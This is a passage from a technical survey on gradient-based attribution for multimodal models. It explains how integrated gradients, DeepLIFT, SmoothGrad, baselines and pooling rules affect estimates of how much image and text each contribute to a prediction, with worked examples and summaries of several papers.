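A gradient can go back to an image's pixels because the model treats their values as continuous. But a model stores a word like "dog" as an entry number in its vocabulary, and no word corresponds to a slightly higher or lower number. For text, the gradient therefore has to stop at the token embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for each word or part of a word.

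Comparing attributions at the pixels with attributions at the token embeddings takes into account everything the model does to either input, but zero means something different in each. A black pixel is an ordinary pixel, while an embedding of all zeros normally matches no word. With gradient times input, a pixel stored as zero always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognised an object by its black outline.

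Many current vision-language models offer a closer match between image and text. *MoMoVL* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes how an encoder and a projection layer turn the picture into image tokens in the same space as the word embeddings, and a language model processes both together. A gradient at this point has the same number of dimensions for an image token as for a word. But it doesn't show what was lost in the image encoder. The image tokens may still get a large share even if the encoder has blurred a small sign beyond recognition.

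Stopping at the inputs to the fusion layer treats each modality's encoder as a black box, so the result doesn't show whether the image features came from the relevant object or the background. It can also change the baseline. Suppose an encoder turns a pixel $p$ into the feature $e = 5 + 0.005\,p$, and the score is $e + t$ with $t = 2$. For $p = 200$ the feature is 6, so at the fusion layer the image gets 6 of 8, or 75%. At the pixel it gets $0.005 \times 200 = 1$ of 3, or 33%. The difference comes from the constant 5, which the encoder produces even for a black image.

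A model that multiplies the modalities together causes a worse problem. Suppose the score is the dot product $s = \sum_i u_i v_i$ of a vector of image features $u$ and a vector of text features $v$. Gradient times input assigns $u_i v_i$ to each image feature and the same $u_i v_i$ to the matching text feature, so the split is 50/50 for every picture and caption, as long as the same pooling applies to both. CLIP computes such a dot product after scaling each vector to length 1. If the gradient is taken just before that scaling instead of after it, the attributions within each modality add up to zero, because rescaling a vector at that point does not change the score.

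### An early case: robots in simulated homes

*MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) measured each modality's share at the fusion layer of four robot-control models, or policies. All four were trained on ALFRED, a dataset of household tasks in simulated homes. At each step, a policy receives the camera view, the written instructions and its previous action, and picks the next action.

Jain and colleagues took the probability of the most likely action as the target score. They considered using the training loss, but its gradient would show what a policy should look at to imitate the expert better, rather than what it used. They computed gradient times input for the features entering the fusion layer, pooled each modality's values with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and converted the results to percentages. The inputs came from expert demonstrations, because most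 policies often fail on their own and get stuck in irrelevant positions, such as facing a wall. For comparison, they repeated the measurement on untrained copies of each policy with five different random initialisations.

| Policy | Shares before training | Shares after training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED baseline | Mostly previous action | Balanced, with vision ahead |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Language slightly ahead |
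| Episodic Transformer | Mostly previous action and vision, very little language | Vision far ahead |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Balanced, with vision ahead |

Jain and colleagues attribute the shares before training to the architecture and the change after training to the data. They also observe that the policies with less skewed initial shares performed better, and that HiTUT performed best of the four. This is weak evidence that more even initial shares help, since the policies also differ in their image encoders, text encoders and fusion networks.

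The skew before training is more informative about the method. A randomly initialised policy has learned nothing about the task, yet in two of the four untrained policies most of the attribution went to the previous action. That share can only come from the design and the starting values, including how many features each modality has and how large those features are. Jain and colleagues did not divide by the number of features because they wanted the shares to show how much room an architecture gives each modality. Some of the skew may remain after training, so a share of 60% means little without the share for the same architecture before training.

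A separate measurement partly supports the language shares. Jain and colleagues multiplied each instruction word's embedding by its gradient, took the largest absolute value as the word's attribution, and calculated the average position of the attribution within the instructions. In MOCA this position moved steadily towards the end as the task progressed, as expected of a policy that follows its instructions in order. The baseline and the Episodic Transformer, which both had low language shares, showed no such trend. It is less clear whether vision or the previous action has the larger share in the baseline. The main analysis puts vision first, but a caption to the plot of shares over the course of a task puts the previous action first.

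### Using the share as a training penalty

If unimodal collapse shows up as a lopsided share, one could train a model to keep its share even. Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, tried this with the same fusion-layer score. They added to the training loss the penalty

$$\sum_m \left| a^m - r^m \right| ,$$

where $a^m$ is the share of modality $m$ and $r^m$ is the desired share. Since the score doesn't involve the encoders, they recommend applying the penalty only to the fusion and classifier layers. They tested it on VGGSound, a collection of video clips labelled by the sounds in them.

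| Training method | Audio/video share | Accuracy | Share with penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 74/26 | 42.20% | 50/50 | 42.01% |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 72/28 | 43.16% | 51/49 | 43.04% |
| Modality dropout (leaving out random modalities) | 59/41 | 44.21% | not reported | not reported |
| Guidance from single-modality models | 57/43 | 49.37% | 50/50 | 49.27% |

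With the penalty, the shares became almost perfectly even, but accuracy fell slightly in all three cases. Balancing the shares therefore did not improve accuracy, even though the more accurate methods had more even shares without the penalty. Yerramilli and colleagues suggest that accuracy may not capture the benefit and call for other measures. They had planned to repeat the experiment on a second dataset, of acted emotions, but reported no results for it.

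An even split may also have been the wrong target. A model trained on audio alone reached 38.89% accuracy, and one trained on video alone reached 25.76%, so a good model of these clips might rely more on sound. Training can also raise the video's share of the attribution without changing the model's predictions. If two video features always have the same value, adding 10 to the weight of one and subtracting 10 from the weight of the other leaves every score unchanged. The video's attribution still increases, because the L2 norm squares each value before adding them, so the two changes don't cancel. The penalty acts on these weights, so a 50/50 share after training is poor evidence that the model has started to use the video.

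*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) argues against any measure of balance based on the joint model's loss, because all the modalities share the gradient that passes through the fusion classifier. It instead trains a small linear classifier on each encoder's output and uses the classifiers' accuracy to adjust how strongly each encoder learns. This avoids the problem with cancelling weights, but it measures how much useful information each modality provides without measuring how much of it the joint model uses.

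### Image and text tokens in recent models

Researchers who compress vision-language models have used plain gradients to compare image tokens with text tokens. They compress by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits and so introduces rounding errors, and they want to know where those errors do the most harm. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MBQ*, gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B a picture with its caption and took the gradient of the training loss at the 13th layer. The average absolute gradient was over ten times larger for text tokens than for image tokens. They then compressed the model to 3 bits, giving errors in image tokens a tenth of the usual weight. Accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, rose from 36.56% to 40.22%, and in a second model, InternVL2-8B, from 44.78% to 46.33%.

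Lee and Lee summed the gradients over all the tokens of each modality, which should favour the image because it has far more tokens. In MolmoE-1B, averaged over 128 captioned pictures, the text total was still 5.56 times the image total (a geometric mean over layers), or about 85% of the two combined. The lowest ratio at any layer was 3.96, or about 80% for text. MolmoE-1B sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, some of which handle mostly text and others mostly images. Storing the text-heavy sub-networks at higher precision generally gave better accuracy than doing so for the image-heavy ones, by up to 4.98%.

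Sensitivity is the right quantity for this purpose, and the compression results support this. But they do not show that text supplies 85% of a caption, because the gradients are of the training loss on the caption's own words, and the text tokens include those words. Part of the ratio therefore reflects how well the start of a caption predicts the rest. Plain gradients also depend on the size of the numbers that represent each token, as they do for pixels.

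The choice of layer makes the figure even harder to interpret. At the last layer of MolmoE-1B, the image gradients are exactly zero, which would give text a share of 100%. Lee and Lee explain that the loss counts only the caption's words, and that no attention step remains after the last layer to carry information from the image positions to the text positions. By then, the image's information has already moved into the text positions. This transfer also happens throughout the earlier layers, so a gradient at a text position in the middle of the model partly reflects the image. The rise in the ratio after the fourth layer may equally come from this transfer or from a declining contribution from the image, which is how Lee and Lee interpret it.

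Other recent work uses gradients to decide when a model is relying too little on the picture. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) starts from a Taylor expansion of the logits, which multiplies each image token, prompt token and earlier output token by its gradient. Its scores, however, sum only the absolute gradients and leave out the token's value, so the comparison again depends on units. *DEX-AR* (2026) compares each generated word's largest sensitivity to the image with its largest sensitivity to the preceding text, and leaves the word out of its heatmap if the sensitivity to the text is larger.

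Ranking individual tokens from all modalities together shows variation between samples that totals averaged over a dataset would hide. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used integrated gradients, which sum gradients along a path from a baseline, to find the most influential tokens in questions about image safety. Fewer than a fifth of the top tokens came from the image in 31% of the samples, more than four fifths did in 26%, and the rest fell in between.

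Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that joint rankings can also undervalue images when the scores come from attention and other internal signals. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two existing methods ranked answer letters and punctuation among the ten most important tokens and included no image patches. Their method keeps the ranking of tokens within each modality, but divides importance between image and text by masking each modality and measuring how far the probability of the response falls. With that correction and a different way of scoring the tokens, seven image patches entered the top ten.

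## Saturated gradients and methods that integrate along a path

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1, then stays flat. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this example to argue for a minimum requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature's attribution must not be zero. Gradients fail this requirement because of saturation, which occurs when a feature has affected the output but small changes to it no longer do.

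### When saturation distorts a modality share

Saturation doesn't always affect the comparison between modalities. When the target score is a probability close to 1, every gradient is tiny, but all of them shrink by the same factor, so each modality's share stays the same.

The share goes wrong when only one modality's branch of the model saturates. Take the score

$$f = \min(1, \text{image}) + 0.2 \times \text{text}$$

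with an image feature of 2 and a text feature of 1. The score is 1.2, of which the image supplies 1 and the text 0.2. At this input the image's gradient is 0 and the text's is 0.2, so gradient times input gives the image a share of 0%. Its actual share of the score is 83%.

Removing the image would reveal its contribution here, since the score would fall by 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a case where removal fails too. If the score is $\min(1, \text{image} + \text{text})$ and both features are 1, removing either one leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are also zero, so both methods assign zero contribution to each input.

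### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input, instead of only at the input. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a target score $F$, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and every feature moves in proportion. The integral is the average gradient along this straight line. In practice a program replaces it with a sum:

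1. Choose a baseline for every input and a number of steps $m$.
2. Build $m$ intermediate inputs, $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Compute the gradient of the target score at each one.
4. Average the $m$ gradients for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x_i'$.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

The last step relies on a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

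$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

In the example with one saturated branch, five steps from a baseline of zero put the image feature at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient of the score with respect to this feature is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the image's attribution is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The text's attribution is 0.2. The total is 1.0, but the score rose by 1.2, so five steps are too few. With 25 steps, the image's attribution is 0.96 and the total is within 4% of the correct value. The exact integral attributes 1 to the image, or 83% of the total. In Shrikumar and colleagues' example, it attributes 0.5 to each input.

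Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. This check is at least as important for a modality share as for a heatmap, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the share is accurate, because an overestimate for the image can cancel an underestimate for the text.

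### What DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad change

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) avoids the many steps by running the model once on the baseline and once on the input, then recording how much each internal unit's activation differs between the two. In the backward pass, it replaces the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input. For $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, $1-x$ goes from 1 to −1 while the unit's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 where the gradient was 0. Carrying this ratio back to the input and multiplying by the change in $x$ gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which equals the change in $f$.

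*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that this rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Chaining the layers together can still give a different result from applying integrated gradients to the whole network, because the chain rule doesn't hold for average gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function in different ways. With inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of one network, and 2 and −1 to those of the other. If the first input were an image and the second a text, the image's share of the absolute attributions would be 75% in one network and 67% in the other with DeepLIFT, but 75% in both with integrated gradients.

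Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well in simple models, but did so poorly and lost completeness in recurrent networks that multiply internal signals. This is a concern for multimodal transformers because their attention layers also multiply computed quantities.

GradientSHAP draws a baseline at random from a set rather than using one fixed reference. It picks a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline, and averages the result over many draws. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that the exact average satisfies completeness relative to the mean output over the baselines, and that if the set contains only one baseline, the method is a random estimate of integrated gradients.

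That estimate can be very rough. The library Captum uses five draws by default. In the example with one saturated branch, each draw from a baseline of zero has an even chance of landing where the image's gradient is 0. All five would land there in one run in 32, and the image would then get an attribution of zero.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, which is that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages their gradients. The gradient maps looked best with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 copies improved them little. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare against, so they judged the maps by how well they picked out the object.

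SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation, because it samples only near the input. If the image feature in the example ranges from 0 to 2, noise of 15% of that range has a standard deviation of 0.3, and fewer than one noisy copy in a thousand falls below 1, where the gradient is not zero. The noise level is also harder to choose for two modalities, because word embeddings, unlike pixels, have no fixed range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that even for pixels, the noise pushes some samples outside the valid range, which adds more noise.

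| Method | What it changes | Image share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Uses the gradient at the input only | 0% |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a line from the baseline | 83% |
| DeepLIFT | Replaces gradients at nonlinear units with ratios of changes | 83% |
| GradientSHAP, five draws | Samples baselines and points on the line | 0% to 91%, depending on the draws |
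| SmoothGrad, times input | Averages gradients around the input | Under 1% |

Smilkov and colleagues note that SmoothGrad's averaging can be combined with other methods, including integrated gradients. That last combination would restore most of the image's share here.

### A baseline for each modality, and a path between them

With two modalities, the baseline consists of one input for each modality. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and all-zero embeddings for text models. They argue that zero embeddings work for text because training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small norms. They also advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero and that the baseline carries no signal.

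The baseline needs to differ from the input in both modalities. If an experimenter starts from a black image but keeps the real question throughout, $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every word, so the image's share is 100% by construction. Likewise, any instruction or formatting token that stays the same in the baseline gets no attribution, however much the model depends on it.

The next choice is whether to move the modalities together or one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two variables, which can be treated as an image feature and a text feature. The score is $\min(\text{image}, \text{text})$, both features are 0 at the baseline, and the input has an image feature of 1 and a text feature of 3. The score rises from 0 to 1 on every path, but how much of that rise is attributed to each modality depends on the path.

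| Path from baseline to input | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Both together, in a straight line | 1 | 0 |
| Image first, then text | 0 | 1 |
| Text first, then image | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the straight line, the image feature is always the smaller of the two, so it alone determines the score. If the image moves first, the score stays at 0 until the text starts to move, and the text gets all the attribution. Each row adds up to 1, so completeness doesn't determine which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the choice between the first row and the last "somewhat subjective".

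Their main argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two variables that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. This symmetry is a good reason to use the straight line for pixels, but a weaker one for comparing an image with a sentence, since the two are hardly ever interchangeable. They also object that averaging over orders takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 pixels have an astronomical number of orders, but two whole modalities have only two.

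Their remaining objection is that changing one feature at a time creates inputs unlike anything in training. Changing one modality at a time does this too, since a real photograph with a blank question is an odd input. But the straight-line path also passes through odd inputs, such as a half-darkened photograph with every word vector at half its length.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the averaged version Baseline Shapley. Occlusion is also closely related. Ancona and colleagues show that replacing one feature with zero gives the same result as integrating its gradient while only that feature changes and the others keep their real values.

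### A current recipe, tested on one word

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to study whether an irrelevant picture affects a model's judgment of a word. They asked five vision-language models to rate about 2,100 words for concreteness (1 to 5) and for how easily they evoke a mental image (1 to 7). The models saw each word with no image, a white image, random noise, a photograph found for that word, or one found for a different word. The rating concerns the word itself, so the picture should make little difference.

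Matching photographs tended to raise the ratings, which made them more accurate for concrete words and less accurate for abstract ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, the root-mean-square error on abstract words rose from 0.77 with no image to 1.07 with a photograph from the ImageNet collection. On concrete words it fell from 1.14 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also had 50 people rate mental imagery for 500 of the words. When the photograph was unrelated to the word, people's ratings averaged 0.05 higher than with a white image, while Qwen2.5-VL's averaged 0.44 higher.

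To see whether the model was relying more on the image, they calculated modality shares for a single word, "nature", which people rate at 2.92 for concreteness. They used layer integrated gradients, which attributes the output to the features at a chosen layer, here the first block of the language model. The target score was the logit of the token the model predicted. The baseline was a black image, with padding tokens in place of the user's text and the formatting tokens unchanged. They used eight steps, summed the attributions within each token, and added up the absolute values of these sums by modality.

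| Image shown with "nature" | Predicted rating | Error | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| Random noise | 3 | 0.08 | 4.5% |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 2.08 | 7.8% |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 2.08 | 9.9% |

The method is evidently not just measuring how much the picture changed, because the figure for the white image is low even though every pixel in it is as far as possible from the black baseline. The rise from 0.2% to 9.9% also fits the change in the prediction, but the first two rows are for the logit of "3" and the others are for the logit of "5".

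The image's small share is also hard to interpret. The user's text includes the rating scale and the instruction to answer with a number, and without these the model would probably not have produced a digit. Much of the text's share may reflect that instruction and have little to do with the choice of 5 over 3. A target that subtracts the logit of "3" from the logit of "5" would cancel whatever raises both equally. Nguyen and colleagues used a target of this kind, the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response, in their work on steering language and vision-language models away from false, toxic or otherwise unwanted responses.

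Jiang and colleagues state that their formula satisfies completeness. The exact integral does, but a sum over eight steps does so only approximately, and they don't give the size of the gap in their description of the method. Eight is well below the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. If the image feature in the saturated example were 20 instead of 2, the first of eight evenly spaced steps would put it at 2.5, already on the flat part. The image's share would then be 0% instead of 83%. Checking completeness would reveal the error, because the attributions would total 0.2 while the score rose by 1.2.

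Work on large models often uses few integration steps because each one requires another forward and backward pass. Nguyen and colleagues used five for two vision-language models and ten for a larger one, Gemma-3-12B. They needed only to find the 20 most influential tokens, which is less demanding than dividing a total accurately between image and text. Changing the model's internal activations based on those tokens did reduce its false statements about images.

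### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients are supposed to capture the stretch of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this with three image classifiers on 2,500 photographs, using 200 integration steps. In Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, on average. The remaining 72% therefore accounts for a tenth of the summed attributions. Yet the absolute attributions from that stretch were 2.5 times as large as those from the stretch where the logit rose. In the other two classifiers, the ratio was 1.8.

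This is possible because the positive and negative attributions on the flat stretch nearly cancel. Completeness constrains only the signed total, so it doesn't reveal the problem. But the problem can distort a modality share built from absolute values, like that of Jiang and colleagues. Suppose the signed attributions are 0.8 for the image and 0.2 for the text, and the flat stretch adds attributions of 1 and −1 on two other words. The signed totals stay the same, but the image's share of the absolute total falls from 80% to 27%.

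Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which stops integrating once the output has made 90% of its change. When they tested it by deleting pixels, its pixel rankings were more faithful to the models, and its attributions changed less when they added slight noise to the image. It also has a drawback that arises only with several modalities. In the example with one saturated branch, the image stops contributing halfway along the path, while the text contributes steadily to the end. Stopping at 90% of the output's rise cuts off about half of the text's contribution and raises the image's share from 83% to 91%.

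*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes fastest. In one of its examples, the gradients 2% of the way from the baseline gave an excellent explanation by themselves, but eight evenly spaced steps would miss that point.

Other methods change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the least important pixels first, which leaves less noise outside the object. According to *IG2* (2024), Guided Integrated Gradients chooses these pixels by the absolute size of their gradients. This ordering is reasonable for pixels, which all have the same units. For an image and a text together, the order would partly depend on the scale on which each is stored, and in the example with $\min(\text{image}, \text{text})$ the order decides which modality gets all the attribution. *IG2* builds both a new path and a new baseline from gradients,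 so its attributions measure something somewhat different from those computed from a black image.

The choice of target can also reduce the noise. Miglani and colleagues point out that when the target is a probability close to 1, its gradients on the flat stretch shrink towards zero. Using a probability as the target doesn't help if the output levels off at an intermediate value.

### Dependence on the baseline

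Critics also object that the result depends on the choice of baseline. In the example with one saturated branch, a black baseline image with a feature value of 0 gives the image modality a share of 83%. A grey baseline with a value of 0.5 would give the image 0.5 and the text 0.2, for an image share of 71%. With a baseline value of 1 or more, the image would get nothing. Completeness holds in all three cases because each set of attributions sums to the change in score from its own baseline.

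*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) argues that every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for information to be missing. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* rejects integrated gradients as a measure of modality contributions, citing sensitivity to the baseline, instability, noise and a failure to capture joint effects. Nguyen and colleagues use the method but acknowledge that the baseline can affect the quality of their attributions.

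One option is to average over many baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) does this with a method called expected gradients, the basis of GradientSHAP. The baselines usually come from the training data, so a modality's share no longer depends on whether someone chose black or grey, but it now measures how the input differs from typical examples. A picture that resembles the average training picture may therefore get a small share even if the model relies on it heavily.

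*FRInGe* (2026) instead defines the reference by the model's output, as the point where the model is most uncertain among its possible answers. This gives "no information" a clear meaning for the prediction as a whole, but a less clear one for each modality. Many pairs of image and text could leave a model equally uncertain, and the measured share of each modality could change depending on which pair is used as the reference.

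Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to calculate the attributions with several baselines. For images of handwritten digits they used all zeros, which is the black background. For DNA sequences they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence. A photograph with a question has no such natural baseline, so a modality share that stays similar under several reasonable pairs of image and text baselines is better evidence than one calculated from a single pair.

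## Turning thousands of attributions into one number per modality

An attribution method produces a number for every image patch and every text token, and often for every coordinate of a token's embedding. To get a modality's share, a researcher pools its numbers into one and divides the result by the total for all modalities. The pooling rule can change which modality appears to dominate.

Suppose a model divides a picture into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches and receives a question of 12 tokens. An attribution method gives half the patches +0.002, the other half −0.002, and every text token +0.08. For a modality with $n$ units (patches or tokens) and attributions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, four common pooling rules are

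$$\text{signed sum} = \sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{absolute sum} = \sum_i |a_i|, \qquad \text{L2 norm} = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i| .$$

A fifth rule ranks the units of all modalities together and counts how many of the top 10% belong to each.

| Pooling rule | Image | Text | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Mean per unit | 0.002 | 0.08 | 2% |
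| L2 norm | 0.048 | 0.277 | 15% |
| Absolute sum | 1.152 | 0.96 | 55% |
| Count in the top 10% | 47 | 12 | 80% |

### What each rule assumes

In a signed sum, positive and negative attributions cancel. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the signed sum is a modality's net contribution to the change in score from the baseline, so 0% means that the image made no net difference. The model may still have used the image, since half of it could have raised the score by 0.576 while the other half lowered it by the same amount. Shares computed from signed sums can also be negative or exceed 100%. If the text contributes 1.3 and the image −0.3, their shares are 130% and −30%, and if the two contributions add up to zero, the shares are undefined.

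The absolute sum, which Parcalabescu and Frank use, counts all this activity, but it also counts any errors in the small attributions. A model that ignores the picture would get the same 55% if the method made an error of 0.002 on every patch, because 576 small errors add up to more than 12 large attributions. Parcalabescu and Frank estimate Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions, so their attributions contain some error, but less of it accumulates because most of their examples have only 16 patches. Masking only the 288 positive patches can help tell evidence from noise. If their attributions are real and their effects add up, the score should fall by about 0.58.

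The L2 norm squares attributions, which reduces the weight of small ones. Jain and colleagues chose it because it includes every feature, unlike the maximum, but gives the many near-zero ones less weight than the absolute sum does. It still grows with the number of units, though only as the square root, so 576 equal patches count 24 times as much as one. It also undervalues many small contributions in the same direction. If all 576 patches had an attribution of +0.002, the image would contribute 1.152 to the score and the text 0.96, but the image's share by L2 norm would still be 15%.

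The mean compares a typical patch with a typical token, so the number of units has no direct effect. The maximum would also give 2% here, but only because all the attributions within each modality are the same size.

The top-10% count comes from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attribution methods for document models. The example has 588 units, so the top 10% has 59 places. The 12 text tokens take the first places, and patches fill the other 47 because there is no more text. The image's share therefore can't fall below about 80%, however strong the text attributions are. This limit matters less for documents, where a page may have hundreds of words and each counts separately for its text, its position in the sequence and its place on the page.

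The count also depends on the cutoff. In the example, the top 12 units include no patches, but the top 20 include eight. The count is easier to interpret alongside each modality's share of all units. Text makes up 2% of the units here but 20% of the top tenth, which correctly suggests that individual tokens have larger attributions than individual patches.

### Where signed addition stops

Many calculations combine signed and absolute sums. Jiang and colleagues, for example, add the signed values within each token, then add the absolute values of those totals across tokens. Opposite effects therefore cancel within a token but not between tokens, and the result depends on how the input is divided into tokens.

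In the 576-patch example, merging each positive patch with a negative neighbour and adding their attributions gives every merged unit 0, so the image's share by absolute sum falls from 55% to 0%. Splitting every patch into four and dividing its attribution equally among them leaves that share at 55%.

| Pooling rule | 576 patches at ±0.002 | 2,304 patches at ±0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0% | 0% |
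| Mean per unit | 2% | 0.6% |
| L2 norm | 15% | 8% |
| Absolute sum | 55% | 55% |
| Count in the top 10% | 80% | 95% |

Both columns have the same picture, model and total attribution. Only the signed sum stays the same under every regrouping. The absolute sum changes only when regrouping merges units with opposite signs.

Cancellation can also occur between modalities. Saifullah and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain why a model classified a scanned page as a budget. Some tokens had strongly positive attributions for text but negative ones for layout, and for some of these the two nearly cancelled. A word with +0.5 for text and −0.5 for layout adds 1 to the absolute total if a researcher counts the two scores separately, but nothing if the researcher adds them together first.

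Hasić and colleagues compute one signed number each for the image, the text and their interaction, and take absolute values only at the last step. They note that the resulting percentages hide signs and cancellation, so they use the signed numbers to identify unusual predictions. Keeping the signed totals is sensible for any method, because a reader can calculate the absolute shares from them but not the reverse.

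### Whether to correct for the number of units

Jain and colleagues chose not to divide each modality's total by its number of units, even though pictures usually have many more units than questions. They reasoned that a model that devotes more features to a modality may rely on it more.

*Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025), a study of benchmarks for detecting misinformation, also prefers a sum, but for a different reason. Its example is a picture with 64 patches and a text with fewer than ten tokens. Most of the patches may show background, so the average patch may contribute less than a word even if the picture matters a great deal. If one patch has an attribution of 0.9, the other 63 have zero, and nine words have 0.1 each, the sum gives the image a 50% share, but the mean gives it only 12%. Cropping the picture to 16 patches that include the important one would raise the mean-based share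 to 36%, even if the model used the same evidence.

Evidence from a related problem also suggests caution. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced models' outputs to the training examples and internal features that influenced them. Image tokens made up about 78% of the sequence in a chest X-ray dataset and 93% in a photo-captioning dataset. Yao and colleagues tried giving image and text tokens equal total weight when estimating the curvature of the training loss, which is one part of the calculation. They then removed the 200 features ranked most influential and measured how much a caption-quality score fell, where a larger fall indicates a better ranking. The score fell by 91.3% without equal weighting and by 77.8% with it, and partial adjustments gave results in between.

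A second correction, which scaled the image and text parts of the calculation to equal size, left the ranking of training examples almost unchanged. Yao and colleagues explain that image and text tokens activate many of the same internal features, and conclude that unequal token counts don't necessarily cause bias. This is only indirect evidence about modality shares, which assign each patch and word to a single modality.

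One argument for correcting for the number of units is that it often reflects a technical choice, such as the image resolution. In the 576-patch example, suppose the attributions of ±0.002 are pure noise and a higher resolution produces 2,304 patches with the same noise on each. The image's share by absolute sum rises from 55% to 83%, although the model still doesn't use the image.

Shares can also favour one modality regardless of what the model uses. Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier on a task that depended only on the image and another on a task that depended only on the text. Gradient times input gave the image 84% of the attribution in the image task and 77% in the text task. The number of units and the scale of the features may both have contributed, and dividing by the number of units would not correct for scale.

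A modality share is meant to measure the total contribution of each input, so an uncorrected sum is the better starting point. Dividing by the number of units reduces noise, but it reduces real contributions by the same factor. Estimating the noise directly is better, for example by repeating a randomized estimate or computing the share for a model known to ignore the picture.

### Equal numbers of units, or groups of equal weight

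One correction is to equalise the number of units before measuring anything, as Parcalabescu and Frank do by fitting the number of patches to the length of the text. In the example, this would mean replacing the 576 patches with 12 blocks of 48 patches each. The absolute sum and the mean then always give the same share, because the number of units cancels out. Errors can also accumulate over only 12 image measurements instead of 576.

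The drawback is that the choice of blocks determines which patch effects cancel. Suppose the effects of the patches add up. If every block contains 24 positive and 24 negative patches, masking any block leaves the output unchanged, and the image's share is 0%. If the positive patches fill the left half of the picture and the negative ones the right half, every block has an attribution of +0.096 or −0.096, and the share is 55%.

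Saifullah and colleagues instead apply a correction after computing the attributions. They collect the numbers that represent a word or an image patch into a group, add up their attributions, and scale the sum by the size of the group:

$$a_{M,k} = w_{M,k} \sum_{i \in G_{M,k}} a_{M,i}, \qquad w_{M,k} = \frac{\min_{M',k'} |G_{M',k'}|}{|G_{M,k}|} .$$

Here $G_{M,k}$ is group $k$ of modality $M$, $|G_{M,k}|$ is how many numbers it contains, and the numerator is the size of the smallest group across all modalities. In that setting, a one-token word has an embedding of 768 numbers, and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels also has 768, so both have a weight of 1. A word that the model splits into three tokens has 2,304 numbers and a weight of 1/3.

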